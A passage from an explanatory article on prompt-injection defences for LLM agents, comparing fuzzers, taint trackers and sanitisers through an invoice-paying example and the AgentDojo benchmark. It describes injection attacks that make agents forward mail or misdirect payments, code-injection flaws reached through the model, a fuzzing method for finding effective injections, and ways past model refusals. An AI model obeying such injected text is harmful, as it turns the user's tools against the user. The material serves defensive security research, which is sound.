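# Fuzzing, taint tracking and prompt sanitisation as defences against prompt injection, and what each one misses

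## Prompt injection and what it means for a defence to cover it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker places text in the model's input that makes it follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. The name dates from 2022. In a chatbot, the result is usually a bad answer. It can be much worse in an agent, a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools to carry out a user's task, because the tools may send email, delete files or move money.

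Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. Researchers have borrowed three techniques from older software security: fuzzing, which searches for failures before release; taint tracking, which follows untrusted data to the actions it could affect; and sanitisation, which removes injected instructions before the model reads them. Each covers part of the problem, but it is easy to overstate how much, partly because people use "coverage" to mean several different things.

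### How an agent works and where the attack enters

A user gives the agent a task in ordinary language. The program puts that task into a prompt, together with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and descriptions of the available tools. The model then writes a tool call, which names a function and gives its arguments. The program runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating these steps until the model produces a final answer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an agent by this loop in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, adds two optional stages: a database lookup, and written reasoning before the call.

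The weak point is the step where the program appends the result. An ordinary program takes different inputs through separate interfaces. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent keeps them all in one context, which the model processes as a single sequence even though developers put separators between the parts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) sets out the trust levels that researchers now usually assume. The system prompt and the user's own request count as trusted. Everything else the agent reads, including web pages, files, emails, tool results and its own stored memory, counts as untrusted, but the model receives it in the same sequence as the trusted text.

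In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a model only ever predicts the next token. He therefore doubts that developers will ever fix prompt injection as completely as they fixed SQL injection, an older flaw that lets attackers insert commands into database queries.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types a message into a company's chatbot that overrides the system prompt, perhaps to extract that prompt or to get an answer the company has forbidden. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who puts instructions into a web page, document or email that the system will later fetch. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other targets.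 The attacker needs no access to the model, only the ability to change something it will read, which NIST calls resource control. The victim is often the user, who made a reasonable request.

The line between direct and indirect injection is sometimes unclear. Greshake and colleagues also describe attackers who trick a user into pasting hostile text, which puts the attacker's words in the trusted part of the prompt. Still, indirect injection is the bigger worry for agents, and 20 of the 37 attack papers in the survey by Wang and colleagues study it.

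People are trying prompt injection outside the laboratory, so far without much skill. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Its analysts looked for well-known injection phrases, had Google's Gemini model classify the candidates by intent, and then reviewed the results by hand. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute count, so the base is unknown. Much of what they found was harmless or self-serving, such as pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to promote a business, and requests that AI agents stay away. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and those were crude. The archive omits most social media, and because it covers only public pages, the search couldn't find injections in private email.

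### An invoice that attacks in four ways

Suppose a user asks an assistant to read and pay an invoice that came by email. The assistant can read and send mail and make payments. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the most widely used test of agents under prompt injection, includes a very similar task, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. Whoever wrote the invoice can attack the user in four ways.

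The obvious attack is to insert a command in the invoice for the assistant to forward the user's other mail to an outside address. NIST lists this outcome among the known risks of putting a model inside an email client.

An attacker can also supply a false value without including any instruction. The invoice is well formed, but it gives the attacker's account number instead of the supplier's. Strictly speaking, this isn't prompt injection, since the assistant does what the user asked and a human clerk could fall for the same trick. But the company still loses the money, and if it has installed a defence against "malicious invoices", it will probably assume that the defence covers this attack.

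An attack that influences the assistant's choice of action is subtler. Suppose the assistant may pay by a scheduled transfer, which the user can cancel, or by an instant one, which she can't. A remark about urgency in the invoice leads the assistant to choose the instant transfer. Both tools are permitted, the amount is right, and none of the attacker's text appears in the payment. Researchers call this implicit influence, meaning that untrusted content changes which action the agent takes without appearing in the action's arguments. In explicit flow, the content does appear in the arguments, either copied or reworded, as with the false account number.

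An attack can also exploit a flaw in the assistant's code. For example, the developer may have added a function that computes totals by running whatever expression the model passes to it. If text from the invoice ends up in that expression, the program executes something the attacker wrote. Unlike the other attacks, this one uses the model only to pass the text along, and the bug is in ordinary code, where a programmer can find and fix it.

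### Three defences, acting at three moments

Fuzzing happens before release. A fuzzer is a program that generates many inputs, runs the system on them and keeps the promising ones for further variation. Here it would generate thousands of invoices and record what the assistant does with each. It needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether a run counts as a successful attack, and it can find only the attacks that the oracle recognises. A fuzzer that checks only for outgoing mail will miss a misdirected payment. Fuzzing doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes the failures it finds. Attackers can also use fuzzing, and Wang and colleagues count it among the ways of generating injections.

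Taint tracking intervenes when the model tries to act. The designer marks sources, where untrusted data enters the system (such as the inbox), and sinks, operations that can do harm if untrusted data reaches or triggers them (such as the payment function). Data from a source carries a taint label, which records that it came from, or was derived from, somewhere untrusted. The label is supposed to stay with the data through every copy and summary. When the model proposes a payment, a policy check (deterministic code outside the model) uses the labels to allow or refuse the call. The check can refuse even if the model has been fooled, because it doesn't depend on the model noticing the attack.

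A sanitiser deletes or rewrites suspected injected instructions before the model reads the input, and passes on the rest. For example, it removes the forwarding command from the invoice but keeps the amount and due date. A detector is cruder because it classifies the whole input as injected or clean, and blocks or flags it if injected. NIST lists both among the current mitigations, but says that no current mitigation fully protects against all attacker techniques.

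Going only by these definitions, the invoice already gives each method a different amount to work with.

| Attack | What a sanitiser could remove | Attacker's data at the sink | What a fuzzer's oracle must recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added command | The command | Probably the outside address, in the send-mail call | Mail leaving for an address that has nothing to do with the task |
| False value | No instruction to remove | The account number, in the payment call | Money going to an account other than the supplier's |
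| Influenced choice | Perhaps nothing, if the wording reads as normal business prose | None | A different choice of tool from the one made on a clean invoice |
| Code flaw | The code, if the filter recognises it | The text itself, in the function that executes it | Attacker-supplied code running |

The cases in the middle rows are hard for every defence. A sanitiser could remove the false account number only if it knew the correct one, as an accounting system would. A taint tracker can detect the number reaching the payment function, but it still needs a rule for what to do next, because the user did ask the assistant to pay whatever account the invoice gives.

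### Three meanings of coverage

For a fuzzer, coverage usually means the share of the program's code paths, or of the agent's possible behaviours, that testing has reached. For a taint tracker, it means the share of data flows from sources to sinks that the labels follow. For a sanitiser or detector, and for most buyers of any of these products, it means the share of attacks that the defence stops.

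High coverage of one kind implies very little about the others. A fuzzer can run every line of the payment function a thousand times without trying a swapped account number, so it reaches full code coverage and misses the false value. A taint tracker can cover every flow and carry the label on that number from the inbox to the bank, but the attacker still gets the money if the policy allows the payment because paying invoices is the assistant's job. Stopping every injected command in a test set doesn't show whether the assistant's code contains an unsafe function.

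The denominators are different too, and I'd argue they matter more than the percentages do.

"Attacks stopped" always means attacks stopped out of a particular collection, because nobody can list every possible attack. An attacker can phrase the same request in endlessly many ways, as David C warns about filters that block known bad phrases. By contrast, a tester can count the lines in a program, and a designer can list the flows in a system once somebody has written down all the sources and sinks.

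### The basic measurements

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes with the defence switched on. A detector's false negatives are injected inputs that it passes as clean, and its false positives are clean inputs that it flags.

A false negative doesn't always lead to a successful attack, since the model may ignore the injection or fail to carry out its instructions. The second kind of failure is common enough to distort results. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest that weak models often fail to achieve the attacker's goal even after the injection has worked. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a sound defence, an incompetent agent, or a defence that refuses everything. A defence that refuses everything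 also has zero utility, so attack success rate and utility are meaningful only when read together.

When injections are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 emails, 10 of which carry an injection. If its detector catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the clean emails, it raises about 100 false alarms and 9 real ones. Google had the same problem in its web scan, where a naive search mostly found research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. In the AgentDojo experiments, a detector that aborted the agent whenever it flagged a tool's output had so many false positives that utility fell significantly.

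### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

AgentDojo comes from researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, and many of the published results on agent defences rest on it. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks, which are legitimate requests, and injection tasks, which are attacker's goals. The 2024 version has 97 user tasks, and Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every injection task in the same setting:

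| Setting | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each test case, the injection sits somewhere that an outsider could plausibly write and the agent must read to do its job, such as the body of an email. Once the agent has run, one function compares the state of the simulated inbox, calendar or bank account before and after the run to check whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Both functions are ordinary code rather than a second language model acting as judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

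They report two measures of utility. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any adversarial side effects, so an injection that stops the agent from finishing the task lowers this score even if it doesn't achieve the attacker's goal.

The benchmark has kept growing, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. The paper also describes a useful control, in which AgentDojo runs an injection task by itself, as an ordinary user request, to show whether the model can do the task at all. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four settings.

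A fixed set of attacks is useful for comparing two models, or one model with and without a defence, on the same cases. It can also prove that a defence fails. It shows how much the defence reduces utility, which a demonstration on a few chosen attacks would hide.

Average success rates need some care because results vary with the task and the wording of the attack. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, while one travel injection task never succeeded because it required two unrelated malicious actions and the agent often managed only one. When the injected message addressed the user by the wrong name, the success rate fell from 45.8% to 23.2%, with no change to the agent or its defences.

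Tool filtering, one of the tested defences, shows how the choice of tasks can make a defence look stronger than it is. The model picks the tools it needs before it reads anything untrusted, and the program withholds the rest. This cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%, but Debenedetti and colleagues explain that in many of the test cases the user's task only reads data while the attacker's has to write or send something. In 17% of cases, the tools the user needs are also enough for the attack, so withholding the others doesn't prevent it. For example, an assistant that has to pay an invoice must keep its payment tool, which an attacker could also use.

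A static test, whose attacks were chosen without regard to the defence, can't establish that the defence will hold against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack in response. Debenedetti and colleagues anticipated this and built AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks, but researchers have often used only the attacks that came with it. Narisetty and colleagues complain that readers take such scores as a measure of resistance to attackers, when they measure resistance to a known set of attacks. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers search for effective injections automatically, but that defences and benchmarks still rely mainly on hand-written templates.

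Every injection task in AgentDojo is an instruction to the agent, so the benchmark's scores mainly measure resistance to added commands. An assistant could resist all 629 cases and still pay an invoice with the wrong account number on it.

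## How AgentFuzz finds unsafe code paths in agent programs

The totals function in the invoice example runs whatever expression the model passes to it. This is a taint-style vulnerability, in which text from an outsider reaches a function that can do harm without proper checks along the way. SQL injection is the best-known case. Web developers have dealt with such bugs for decades and have good tools for finding them, including fuzzers. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, a fuzzer adapted to programs in which a language model sits between the outsider and the dangerous function.

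### How text gets from a prompt to a sink

In an ordinary web application, program code passes text from the input form to the sink, but in an agent, part of that path runs through the model. Liu and colleagues describe a popular open-source agent with a tool for searching documents. When a user sent a prompt through the agent's web interface, the model replied with the name of a tool and content for it, and the program passed the content to the named tool. The search tool checked that the content included a certain keyword, then passed part of it to eval, a Python function that runs text as code. Anyone who could send the agent a message could therefore run code on its server if the message led the model to choose that tool and copy the right words into the call. The developers have since patched the flaw.

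This can happen even when the model works correctly and passes along exactly what the user asked it to. The developer's mistake is trusting the model's output as though it were part of the program.

Other sinks run operating-system commands or database queries. Some fetch a web address, so an attacker who controls the address can make the server contact machines on its internal network (server-side request forgery, or SSRF). Others fill in page templates, and some template systems execute code inside a template.

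### Why older tools struggle with agents

A static taint analyser traces assignments and function calls through a program's code, without running it, and reports any path from a source to a sink. To follow data through a function call, it needs a summary of how the function's output depends on its input. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, point out that no such summary exists for a call to a language model. A model may copy a value from its prompt, paraphrase it, reduce it to a yes or no, or ignore it. Widely used analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep don't treat a model's reply as a source of untrusted data, and a developer who marked every reply as untrusted would get many false alarms.

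Agents also make heavy use of indirect calls. The program picks a tool by the name in the model's reply, so the line of code that calls the tool doesn't show which function will run. LLMSmith, an earlier static analyser for applications that use language models, works out which function calls which by matching strings. It draws some false connections and misses some real ones.

A fuzzer runs the program and records what happens, so it doesn't have to guess about connections. But conventional fuzzers such as AFL make new inputs by flipping bits and altering bytes. This works well on an image file, where one changed byte can send the program down a different branch, but in a request written in English it mostly produces typos. The model then either ignores the typos and chooses the same tool as before, or can't interpret the request. To get the agent to use a different tool, the fuzzer has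 to change the meaning of the request.

### How AgentFuzz works

AgentFuzz is a directed greybox fuzzer. "Directed" means it targets chosen places in the code instead of exploring everything, and "greybox" means it collects some information about the program's internals during a run, such as which functions executed.

Liu and colleagues listed sinks by hand, covering functions that run code or commands, query databases, fetch web addresses and render templates. AgentFuzz begins with static analysis, using CodeQL to find every call to these functions in the agent's code, and treats each call site as a separate target. It then traces backwards from each site through the callers, collecting class and method names, until it finds no more callers. For the invoice assistant, the call chain might run from eval to a compute_total method in an InvoiceCalculator class.

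Those names are useful because developers choose them to tell the model what each tool is for. AgentFuzz gives the chain to a language model, which infers what the component does, writes a request that should make the agent use it, and checks that the request fits. Here it might ask the agent to add up the line items on an invoice. AgentFuzz produces one of these first requests, called a seed, for every call chain it finds.

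Next, AgentFuzz sends the seed to the agent, records the execution trace (the functions that ran) and gives the seed a score:

F = αS + βD − P

S is a semantic score from 0 to 10. A language model rates how closely the names in the trace match the names in the target chain in meaning. D is a distance score equal to x to the power −k, where x is the length of the shortest path through the program from any function in the trace to the sink. P is a penalty that grows by 0.2 each time AgentFuzz selects the same seed and by 0.1 each time it selects the same call chain, which stops it from working on one unpromising request forever. AgentFuzz always varies the seed with the highest score next.

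Both α and β are 0.5 and k is 1, so meaning can add up to 5 points to the score, while distance adds at most half a point to a seed that is one step or more from the sink. Relying more on meaning helps when an indirect call hides the connection to the sink. AgentFuzz then counts the distance as infinite and D falls to zero, so several seeds may tie at zero on distance even though one triggered a tool very similar to the target and the others triggered something unrelated.

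AgentFuzz varies a seed in one of two ways, and a language model chooses between them based on where the last run went wrong. If the agent called the wrong tool, the functionality mutator rewrites the request to bring its meaning closer to the target. The mutator keeps a history of earlier attempts on that seed, with their traces and scores, to avoid repeating mistakes.

If the agent called the right tool but the run stopped at a condition in the code, AgentFuzz uses its argument mutator. Suppose the totals function evaluates an expression only when the text includes a currency code. The mutator runs the function with its actual values while tracking the conditions they must satisfy, a method called concolic execution. A constraint solver then calculates a value that would pass. AgentFuzz has to deliver this value through an English prompt, so it finds the longest stretch of text shared by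 the prompt and the argument, treats this as the part the model copied, and replaces it with the new value.

Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test payload, such as a command to print a number. Its oracle is a set of hooks on the sink functions, and it reports a vulnerability only if the payload arrives there in a form that would take effect. This check does not rely on a language model's judgement of whether a request looks dangerous.

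### What it found in 20 agents

Liu and colleagues tested 20 open-source agents that people can reach through a web service, including AutoGPT, LangFlow and Microsoft's TaskWeaver. All had more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, and 13 had more than 10,000. Both the fuzzer and the agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o. AgentFuzz found 828 sink call sites and spent up to five minutes on each. The run took 69 CPU hours, or about two hours for each vulnerability found, and cost at most $6.90 per agent in model fees.

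AgentFuzz reported 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents, and manual review confirmed all of them. In the paper's itemised list, 13 are code injections, 10 are server-side request forgeries (SSRF), 5 are operating-system command injections, 4 are SQL injections and 2 are template injections. The list includes identifiers for 23 of them from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, although the number is 27 in one passage of the paper.

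A model might pass on a harmless test payload but refuse a harmful one, so Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with realistic payloads and exploited all 34 vulnerabilities. In 14 cases they needed a technique for getting around the model's instructions or refusals, and in the other 20 they needed none. They noticed that agent developers often write a safety rule into the prompt where a traditional developer would have written a check in code. TaskWeaver's prompt, for instance, included an instruction for the planner to reject requests with security risks.

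AgentFuzz was far more precise than LLMSmith when both were run on the same 20 agents. LLMSmith reported 342 vulnerabilities, of which 10 were real, so its precision (the share of reports that are correct) was 2.92%. AgentFuzz's was 100%, which Liu and colleagues describe as 33 times higher. A developer using LLMSmith would have to read about 34 reports for each real bug. AgentFuzz also supplies a request that triggers the bug with each report, so the developer can reproduce it.

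LLMSmith missed 25 known vulnerabilities in these agents. It missed 9 because of indirect calls and the other 16 because its list contained only three sink functions.

Liu and colleagues also switched off parts of AgentFuzz to see how much each contributed:

| Version | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Full system | 34 |
| Scoring by distance alone, without meaning | 27 |
| Seeds chosen at random | 26 |
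| No mutation, first requests only | 25 |
| Stock prompts and payloads in place of generated seeds | 19 |

The generated seeds matter most. They reach 25 of the 34 vulnerabilities without any mutation, so a sensible request based on a tool's name is often enough to reach the unsafe code. The distance score, the standard guide in directed fuzzing, helps little here by itself, finding only one more vulnerability than random choice did.

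### How many it missed

A precision of 100% means that none of AgentFuzz's reports were false alarms, so they are worth reading. Precision doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities a tool misses. That requires recall, the share of real vulnerabilities that the tool reports. Liu and colleagues give a recall of 97%, or 34 out of 35, but AgentFuzz itself had found almost all of those 35. They had looked for an independent collection of known vulnerabilities in agents and couldn't find enough of them.

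The better evidence comes from a manual check of 83 randomly sampled call sites that AgentFuzz had not reported. In 78 of them, users had no way to control what reached the sink. In 4, strict checks blocked anything harmful. The remaining one was a real vulnerability in an agent called Devika, where the payload is stored after the first message and reaches the sink only during a second exchange. AgentFuzz can't find bugs of this type because it tests one prompt at a time.

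AgentFuzz missed one vulnerability in the sample of 83 call sites. At the same rate, it would have missed about ten among the nearly 800 call sites it cleared, which would put recall near 78%. Because the sample is small, the true number of misses could be as high as fifty. This estimate covers only calls to functions on the list. AgentFuzz doesn't count calls to dangerous functions that aren't on the list, so neither the 828 call sites nor the sample of 83 includes them.

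### Static analysis with the model as the source

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses static analysis and fixes its main weakness by treating the model's output as the taint source. The tool starts with 97 known functions that return text from a language model, 49 from model providers and 48 from libraries that wrap them. Developers often write their own wrappers, so the tool uses a language model to identify those from the surrounding code. It then traces the output through the program to any of 236 sink functions.

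This produces many false alarms, which TaintP2X tries to remove with further help from a language model. It drops a path if the developer hard-coded the whole prompt, since an attacker couldn't influence the reply, or if a check along the way makes the data safe. Because TaintP2X never runs the agent, it needs no working installation and can scan thousands of projects. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had to set up each agent and attach their instruments by hand.

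He and colleagues compared the tools on 35 known vulnerabilities. TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz 7. Those totals are unfair to AgentFuzz, which couldn't analyse 23 of the cases at all. Most of the 23 were in libraries such as LangChain, which developers use to build agents and which lack a running service for AgentFuzz to talk to. The table gives the number found out of the number each tool could analyse:

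| Kind of vulnerability | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz | TaintP2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 17 of 22 | 3 of 4 | 18 of 22 |
| SQL injection | none analysed | 3 of 3 | 4 of 7 |
| Reading or writing files | none analysed | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| SSRF | none analysed | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 17 of 22 | 7 of 12 | 27 of 35 |

AgentFuzz found none of the four file vulnerabilities, and its list of sinks includes no functions for opening files. Of the other three kinds, it found 7 of the 8 vulnerabilities it could analyse. TaintP2X missed two of those seven, so neither tool can replace the other.

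He and colleagues then ran TaintP2X on 4,772 open-source projects. It reported 101 suspicious paths across 75 projects, and 74 of those paths ended in functions that run code or commands. The paper counts 78 real reports and 36 false ones, a precision of 68%, but these add up to 114 rather than 101. Before a language model pruned the results, precision was 36%, but the results included 95 real paths, so the pruning seems to discard some real bugs along with false ones. The team sent 40 reports to developers, who had confirmed 7 and fixed 5 when the paper appeared. Static analysis also has trouble with code that a program imports or generates while running, which is common in agents, and TaintP2X reads only Python.

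TaintP2X checks whether an outsider can influence the prompt, while Xu and colleagues studied how much of the outsider's text survives in the reply. They collected 9,083 pairs from 4,154 real Python files, each matching a value inserted into a prompt with the model's output, and sorted them into 24 categories, from verbatim copying to complete absence. For example, translating a customer's message preserves its content, while rating its sentiment from 1 to 5 leaves only a number. They used the categories to predict whether taint should pass through a given model call. Together with a second check by a language model, this reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.923 on 353 pairs labelled by experts.

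This is useful for cutting false alarms, but the categories are based on ordinary inputs. Xu and colleagues had a language model guess a plausible value for each slot in the prompt, then recorded the outputs. An attacker wouldn't stick to plausible values. A hostile customer message could get the model to reply with something other than a rating, and if the program passes that reply to a sink, the analyser will have dropped a warning that was needed. Xu and colleagues got good results when they tested their method on six real vulnerabilities in the agent framework OpenClaw, but six is too few to settle whether it holds up against attackers.

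### Vulnerabilities spread over several tools

Some unsafe paths run through more than one tool. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it to a file and runs the file. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they run a stranger's text from a web page on the user's machine. Testing the tools one at a time will not reveal a problem with the search or the download.

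ChainFuzzer first identifies tools whose inputs can reach a sink. It then works backwards to find other tools that could feed them, either because one tool's output fits another's input or because one writes a file or database record that another reads. A language model discards combinations that no sensible task would require. ChainFuzzer then writes a request that should take the agent through the whole chain. In a sample of 200 chains, the first version of the request got the agent to follow the intended chain in only 27% of runs. ChainFuzzer compares each failed run with the plan and repairs the request where it went wrong, for instance by adding a missing step. These repairs raised the figure to 95%. ChainFuzzer keeps a request only if it works five times in a row, and then inserts a payload and checks the sink.

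Wu and colleagues tested ChainFuzzer on 20 open-source agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, including 13 that AgentFuzz had also been tested on. The agents had 998 tools between them, 199 of which could reach a sink. ChainFuzzer ran for 68 hours and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the agents. Of these vulnerabilities, 302 required more than one tool. When Wu and colleagues disabled the search for chains, only 63 were left.

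The counts of 365 vulnerabilities for ChainFuzzer and 34 for AgentFuzz don't show that ChainFuzzer is ten times better. ChainFuzzer's count is higher than the number of tools with a reachable sink, so many of the chains must end at the same sink, and one repair could fix several vulnerabilities. Both systems also use the same categories of sink, and neither looks for unsafe file access.

ChainFuzzer comes closer to indirect prompt injection. In 140 of the 365 cases, the payload came from outside content, such as a web page or a stored file, rather than from the user's request. SSRF arose more often from outside content (53 cases) than from the user (44), which makes sense because agents often pick up web addresses from the pages they read. However, ChainFuzzer still writes the user's request and adjusts it until the agent calls the right tools in the right order, and a real user may never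 ask for that sequence. The 140 cases are therefore good evidence that hostile content can reach a sink once the agent is making those tool calls, but much weaker evidence that the content could trigger the calls while the agent was doing something else for an innocent user.

The experiments also suggest that a model's refusals are a poor substitute for fixing the vulnerability. Wu and colleagues tested 100 of the confirmed vulnerabilities five times each with the original payload, which worked in 18% of trials. When they varied the payload's form, it worked in 89%. A developer who tried the obvious attack a few times might well conclude that the agent was safe.

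### What this does for the invoice assistant

AgentFuzz is well suited to finding the flaw in the totals function. Its list of dangerous functions includes eval, the totals function's name hints at what a prompt should request, and the oracle detects the payload when it reaches eval. The flaw is also easy to fix. Liu and colleagues recommend replacing eval in calculators with a function that can only do arithmetic.

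In AgentFuzz's threat model, the attacker types the prompt, but the invoice came by email from somebody else. The difference often won't matter for this bug, because if a typed request can reach the totals function, the developer will fix the function, and the fix will also stop text that arrives in an invoice. But if the function accepts only text that another tool has extracted from an attachment, AgentFuzz's payload may never reach the sink, because AgentFuzz puts it in the prompt and relies on the model to copy it into the argument. ChainFuzzer can put the payload in the attachment instead. TaintP2X could also report the path, since He and colleagues explicitly include attackers who plant text in files that the agent reads.

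None of these tools would report the other attacks on the invoice assistant. A hidden command to forward the user's mail makes the assistant call the send-mail function, which works as its developer intended. The payment function also works as intended when it sends money to the wrong account. Neither function executes the text it receives as code, and no line of code is the bug.

If the developer added the payment function to the list of sinks, the oracle would flag it every time a user asked the assistant to pay an account, because text from the prompt would reach the function's arguments. AgentFuzz's perfect precision depends on sinks that an outsider's code should never reach, whereas an outsider's account number usually should reach a payment function. TaintP2X already has this problem on a small scale. Two of its 101 reports concern a sink that attaches content to an email, a function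 that any assistant that sends attachments has to use.

Adding the payment functions to the list wouldn't help with the remark about urgency, because it leaves no text in the call for these tools to find. Catching that attack requires an oracle for actions rather than for code. Blocking the misdirected payment requires knowing where the account number came from and what the user asked for, and that information is available only while the agent is running.

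## How AgentVigil and VeriGrey test an agent's behaviour

AgentVigil and VeriGrey plant text where an agent will read it and check what the agent does next. They look for attacks in which the agent's code works correctly but the model makes the wrong decision. AgentFuzz and similar tools can't find these attacks because they look for bugs in the code.

### Fuzzing the model's decisions

The tester supplies an ordinary user task, such as paying an invoice, and a goal for the attacker, such as forwarding the user's mail. The fuzzer chooses a seed from a pool of injected texts and has a language model write a variation on it. It places the variation in content the agent will read during the task, perhaps the body of the invoice, and runs the agent from start to finish. An oracle then checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The fuzzer adds promising variations to the pool and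 repeats the process.

*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier form of this loop to test OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as a chat model without tools. Its oracle only had to check the model's reply for a secret code or a set phrase.

With an agent, the oracle has to examine actions. Forwarded mail and misdirected payments are fairly easy to check, but the effect of the remark about urgency is harder to check because the assistant is allowed to use either kind of transfer. A tester could run the assistant a hundred times on a clean invoice and a hundred times on one with the remark, then compare how often it chose the instant transfer. AgentVigil and VeriGrey don't make this comparison. On AgentDojo they use the benchmark's own checks, each of which tests for one explicit attacker goal, so they too would miss the remark's influence on the choice of transfer.

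Agent runs are also slow and expensive. A conventional fuzzer may try thousands of inputs a second, but each agent run takes several calls to a language model. AgentVigil's search on AgentDojo generated only 30 new injections, and VeriGrey stopped after at most 100 runs per user task. Both systems therefore put a lot of effort into choosing what to try next.

### How AgentVigil chooses a seed

*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can use the agent as any customer could but can't see inside it. The attacker learns only whether each attempt worked, so if the first 50 attempts all fail, the attacker can't tell which ones came close.

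AgentVigil gets around this partly by starting with a good collection of injection templates, gathered from earlier research and online sources, so that some attempts succeed early. It also tries each injection on many combinations of user task and attacker's goal, which turns a yes-or-no result into a proportion. The score for an injection is

score = (s + w × b) / m

where m is the number of combinations tested, s is the number of successes, and b is the number of those successes on combinations that no earlier injection had broken. The weight w sets how much new successes are worth. With w at 1, an injection that succeeds on 4 combinations out of 20, 3 of them new, scores 0.35. One that succeeds on 5 out of 20 but breaks nothing new scores 0.25.

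Always picking the highest score would be a mistake. The fuzzer would keep rewording its early favourite and never find out whether a weaker seed had better descendants. AgentVigil handles this with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which have the same problem in deciding which moves to examine further. The tree records which injection came from which. Leaving out a tiny constant, AgentVigil ranks every seed in it by

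priority = score + C × √(log(N + 1) / n)

Here n is the number of variations descended from the seed, N is the sum of those counts over all seeds, and C sets how strongly the fuzzer favours seeds it has rarely tried. Suppose C is 0.5 and N is 99. A seed with a score of 0.60 and 40 descendants gets a priority of 0.77, while a seed with a score of 0.40 and 4 descendants gets 0.94, so the fuzzer tries the lower-scoring seed. By the time that seed has 20 descendants, its priority has dropped to about 0.65, below the other seed's. Wang, Siu and colleagues skip the deep lookahead of a full tree search because each new injection takes so many agent runs to evaluate.

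A small language model then writes the variation. It may shorten, expand or rephrase the seed, combine two seeds, or write something new in the same style.

### AgentVigil's results by benchmark and model

Wang, Siu and colleagues used AgentDojo and VWA-adv, a benchmark of agents that carry out tasks on web pages with text and images. They split the tasks in each benchmark into two sets and searched for injections using one set, against OpenAI's o3-mini for AgentDojo and GPT-4o for VWA-adv. They then tried the five best injections on the remaining tasks and on other models. On AgentDojo, a case counts as a success if any of the injections works, so the rates are higher than for a single attempt. The table gives the rates for the remaining tasks.

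| Benchmark | Model | Benchmark's own attacks | AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | o3-mini (used in the search) | 34% | 65% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| AgentDojo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o (used in the search) | 44% | 59% |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 54% |
| VWA-adv | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 50% | 67% |
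| VWA-adv | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 42% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the table is a better guide to the method than to current products. AgentVigil roughly doubled the success rate against o3-mini, and its injections still worked on unseen tasks. They were much less reliable against other models. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they did worse than both benchmarks' own hand-written attacks, so a tester who relied on them alone would have underestimated the risk for that model. Wang, Siu and colleagues suspect that simpler wording works better on Claude.

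On the tasks used in the search, AgentDojo's attacks had a 38% success rate against o3-mini, compared with 71% for AgentVigil's. But AgentVigil's starting collection had already reached 63% before any fuzzing, so the search added only 8 points. For GPT-4o on VWA-adv, the starting collection reached 54%. The paper's abstract gives the final success rate as 70%, but its results table gives 60%.

The search helps somewhat, though. When Wang, Siu and colleagues replaced the scoring and tree search with random choice, the fuzzer improved much more slowly. Its progress stopped after about four rounds when they started with AgentDojo's attacks instead of their own collection.

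### Why VeriGrey follows tool calls

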